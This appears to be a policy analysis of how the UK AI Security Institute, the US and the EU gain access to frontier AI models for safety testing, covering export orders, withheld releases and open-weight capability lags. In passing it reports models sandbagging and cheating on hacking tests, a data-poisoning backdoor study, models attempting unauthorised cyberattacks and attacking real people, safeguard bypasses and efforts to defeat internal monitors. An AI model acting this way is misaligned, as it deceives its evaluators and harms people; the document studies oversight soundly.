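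A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents with some safety filters disabled. The results show only a model's minimum ability, because a better tester might get more out of it, or the model might recognise the test and hold back. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose, and in July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

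An evaluator who has the weights can retrain the model, as a determined attacker would. In October the Institute examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data to make them safer. The filtering worked, but further training could undo some of the protection, which nobody could have learned by sending the models questions. Having the weights also lets an evaluator keep its tests secret from the developer, and AISI says that some safety research requires weights.

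Training records matter most when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. An evaluator who could only query a model from AISI's data-poisoning study would have to guess the secret trigger phrase, but an evaluator with the training data could search it for suspicious documents. The experts who judged South Korea's national models could read training logs, but only because the government was paying for the chips.

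Evaluators can get early access to a model without getting deep access. AISI has tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and such snapshots may differ from the version customers receive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank, warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better. Developers admit that many of their tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a good score before release does not show how a model will perform in a real attack.

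Nobody has settled how much access is enough. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers who received special versions of models did not understand what kind of access they had. Such an evaluator might test a more restricted version than an attacker could reach, and then report that the model is safe.

### The June export order

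In early June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for approved organisations, had fewer. AISI had tested both before launch. On 12 June the US government required licences for any foreign access, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, officials acted after another company claimed it could get round Mythos's safeguards. They first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable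 5 was available worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards.

Sovereign computing did not protect anyone from the order. British businesses lost access to the models despite Isambard-AI, because the models ran on servers subject to American law. The European Union had much more public computing than Britain, but that did not protect it either. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days.

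eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI could still test Mythos 5 while the government was restricting it to selected American organisations. AISI was running Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked real people during a test. Governments and companies can evidently choose to treat a foreign evaluator differently from foreign customers.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

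Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations use Anthropic's strongest hacking models to find and fix software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from AISI before launch. AISI could not buy access after the launch, as it could with a public model.

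The gap mattered because AISI was well placed to check an improvement that Anthropic was reporting. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations did not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had seen how Mythos 5 behaved outside a simulation, but could not repeat its own test on Mythos 5.1.

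Anthropic has given no public reason for leaving AISI out. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

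The request is the most obvious explanation for Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners, which supports this explanation. However, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. That could still fit if American officials had already finished with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had also paused some outside tests of hacking ability after the July incident, which could explain its caution about AISI, but not why it was less cautious about American organisations.

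On 22 September, two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test them first. AISI could query the models like any customer once they were on sale, so withholding them before launch would mainly have delayed its testing and prevented it from testing without safeguards.

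The White House reversed its request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company heads together. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

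Published accounts of the reversal do not mention any of Britain's sovereign assets. The assets may have played a part in private bargaining, but ministers attributed the reversal to diplomacy.

### Finding weaknesses without the power to act

Access to a model does not let AISI stop its launch. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a peer said that before Fable 5 and Mythos were released, AISI had found ways round their safeguards, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer asked the government for a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK.

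According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates, the minister said that AISI had tested the models and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on precautions. She also said existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors. She did not say whether Anthropic had repaired the weaknesses before the launch. Such repairs would have been the best evidence that voluntary cooperation was working.

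Sector regulators can deal with a bank that uses a model badly, but no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps a stranger make a weapon. A power to delay would have drawbacks too. British defenders would have to wait while attackers elsewhere used the model, and companies might show AISI less if it could block their products. A British decision would not bind other governments, so a dangerous model could still reach Britain through users abroad.

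The American government acted in the same month on what seems to have been weaker evidence. AISI had tested the models but could only advise. The Department of Commerce relied at least partly on another company's claim, yet it could immediately cut off foreign users. The tighter safeguards on Fable 5 suggest that a government can change a product by stopping its sale. But the order had no published criteria and disrupted customers around the world, including American ones.

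MPs have raised the same gap over other models. In another exchange on Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualised images. A minister pointed to rules on how people use AI, and to new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the law on illegal content. Those rules can punish or restrict a harmful service after it launches, but they do not let anyone decide beforehand whether it may launch.

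Evaluators are still devising tests, so a warning can also arrive after a model's launch. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Several weeks after the release, on 28 September, AISI published an evaluation in which the model attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Even a regulator that could delay launches would therefore need the power to act on models already in use.

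The clause on inspecting AI companies, which British ministers proposed in October, would give the government some authority of its own. It would help if a company refused to cooperate, but not much if the company did not offer the model in Britain or if Washington had told it to refuse.

### Voluntary agreements, law and government pressure

Britain got early access to models by asking for it. AISI was testing models before release by February 2024, three months after its founding, and companies have since cooperated more, though no statute required them to. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how AISI and its American counterpart had helped strengthen their safeguards, and Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that the developers had given the evaluators "deep system access". AISI has also tried to defeat the internal monitors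 that AI companies use to watch their own models, which few regulators could do without the companies' help.

Outsiders cannot tell how complete this cooperation is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests. Yet in September the Cabinet Office announced that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, to show that cooperation was continuing. A list of the models AISI tested before release, published after each launch, would show which companies had stopped taking part.

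The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce requests for information about general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. On paper, it has a right to the same access as the developer's own staff, which covers every level in the table except some training records. The Commission can request those records as documents.

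Four months is too short to judge how well these powers work, but the best-documented European test since August was arranged through negotiation. In September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks with Anthropic, but it still did not have Mythos 5.1. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access voluntarily because it is a regulator. A legal power may therefore make informal access harder to get, which is a drawback while the office is too small to use the power often.

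The AI Act also applies only to models that a company places on the European market. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of American organisations, so the Commission would have had a weak basis for demanding access to it. The same problem could arise with the most dangerous models, since they may be the ones that companies sell least widely.

American export law could obstruct Europe's power to demand access to models, even those on sale in Europe. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the largest closed models under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the legal authority behind it remains. If Washington revived the rule and refused a licence, a company ordered to give its weights to Brussels would have to break either American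 or European law. If it withheld them, the Commission could fine it or take its model off the market, which would also hurt European customers.

The US government uses both invitation and pressure to get access to models. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government a preview of their most capable models up to 30 days before general release. According to Chatham House, the original plan was for 90 days, and lobbying reduced it. Participation is voluntary, but what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order puts pressure on companies to take part. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

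The American arrangements get results but are hard for outsiders to check. The threshold for which models the government previews is classified. Organisations on the left and right jointly asked the administration to release its testing framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The European rules are public, so a company or a court can dispute how the Commission uses them, while an American developer has less to appeal to and a foreign evaluator has nothing to appeal to.

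The American government got this access from the private companies that developed the models. It can press them because they operate under its laws, want its contracts and need its permission to export. A country without such companies cannot gain the same influence by buying chips, though it might gain some if its own programme eventually produced a leading developer.

### How much open-weight models reveal about the frontier

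A state needs no permission to inspect a model it owns or can download, though only a few such models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, come with their training data. How useful open-weight models are for oversight depends on how closely they resemble the closed models that evaluators worry about.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that each one matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This held at every level of difficulty, from tasks that suit a technically trained beginner to tasks that need ten years of experience. On a simulated attack across a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap was closing.

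A lag of four to seven months can mean a large gap in hacking ability, which has been growing fast. AISI says the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, the newest closed models can complete tasks two to about three and a half times as long as the best open-weight models can.

AISI's estimate covers only hacking, not biology or deception. AISI did not make a special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps it had seen in two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

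An evaluator who had only open-weight models could miss a dangerous ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable closed models managed this on about 20 of the 41. On the network simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models could not have done as much.

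Open-weight models are worth testing for their own sake because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Anyone can remove their safeguards and run them in private, so their abilities are a fair guide to what criminals will soon be able to do. Evaluators can also use them to develop methods before trying them on closed models. But a state that finds a dangerous ability in a model it has downloaded is too late to prevent the release. It can still warn defenders and restrict companies that offer the model as a service.

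The lag gives defenders time to prepare. When AISI finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have only about four to seven months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. They get all of that time only if AISI has early access to the closed model. A delay of six weeks, roughly the time between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the White House's reversal, would use up between a fifth and a third of it.

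### Whether domestic capability gives bargaining power

Supporters of sovereign programmes can accept all this and still argue that domestic capability helps a state negotiate. In the June debate the minister described sovereignty as "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning technologies that other countries cannot do without. She said the government was investing £1.6 billion, with £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and £1.1 billion for AI hardware, of which up to £400 million would buy new types of chip.

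A few companies do give their countries this sort of leverage. The Dutch firm ASML dominates the market for machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. Woodward and Rogoyski list both among the strengths that states could use to negotiate access to AI. Britain has promising chip designers but no company in a comparable position, and a £1.1 billion plan is unlikely to create one soon. The argument fits the Netherlands better than it fits most countries now building data centres.

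AISI's expertise may give Britain more bargaining power than its hardware does. The minister said that AISI had early access because developers respected it, and the timing partly supports this. AISI was testing closed models before release in early 2024, when Isambard-AI was still under construction, whereas ENISA had to negotiate for months in 2026. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so a company that wants good outside testing has a reason to use AISI.

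The White House asked for a hold despite that reason. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a network of safety institutes that depends on American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and a more capable AISI might seem more intrusive to American officials. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against so firm a prediction, but it happened only two months ago.

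The other possible benefit is a fallback. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Woodward and Rogoyski's figures suggest that this is feasible, since a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. On those figures, a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model could handle confidential documents and sort security alerts if American models became unavailable, but testing it would not reveal what the newest models can do.

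A cheaper fallback is to keep copies of open-weight models. Even Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Public computing is useful for running the model, which is harder because its developer recommends at least 64 linked AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights domestically, since a government can close a download site as easily as a paid service. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. China could also stop its companies from publishing the next generation.

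Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic. It can buy computing, evaluation skills and national models, but cannot buy continued access to American frontier models on its own. They want dependent states to negotiate guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops.

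Events in the weeks after they published this in August supported part of their argument, that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it. In September the White House restricted foreign access again, this time by request. Ministers then regained access by negotiating with Washington, which supports the view that diplomacy sets the terms.

But the case for relying on guarantees is weaker than Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. Britain already had an agreement of this kind. In April 2024 the British and American safety institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but this did not prevent the September request. The paper's own history of satellite navigation also weakens the case, since they write that Europe built Galileo because assurances from even a friendly state are "never fully credible". They answer that guarantees should be enforceable, but do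 not explain who would enforce one against the United States.

Their proposal is also mostly about users. RUSI distinguishes defenders who use a model to find flaws in their own systems from governments and independent evaluators who assess the model itself. A guarantee that British hospitals and banks could keep using Claude would not entitle AISI to a version without safeguards, or to any version before release. An agreement for evaluators would have to state the level of access, how many weeks before launch it begins, and whether the evaluator may publish its findings.

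Such an agreement might be easier to obtain than one for every British user. It would give perhaps a hundred vetted specialists access to a model, and AISI could share its results in return, as it did when it tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart. Washington could reasonably object because of the July incident, when AISI let agents reach the open internet and noticed only days later. AISI's work on more secure test sites may therefore improve its access to models more than another supercomputer would.
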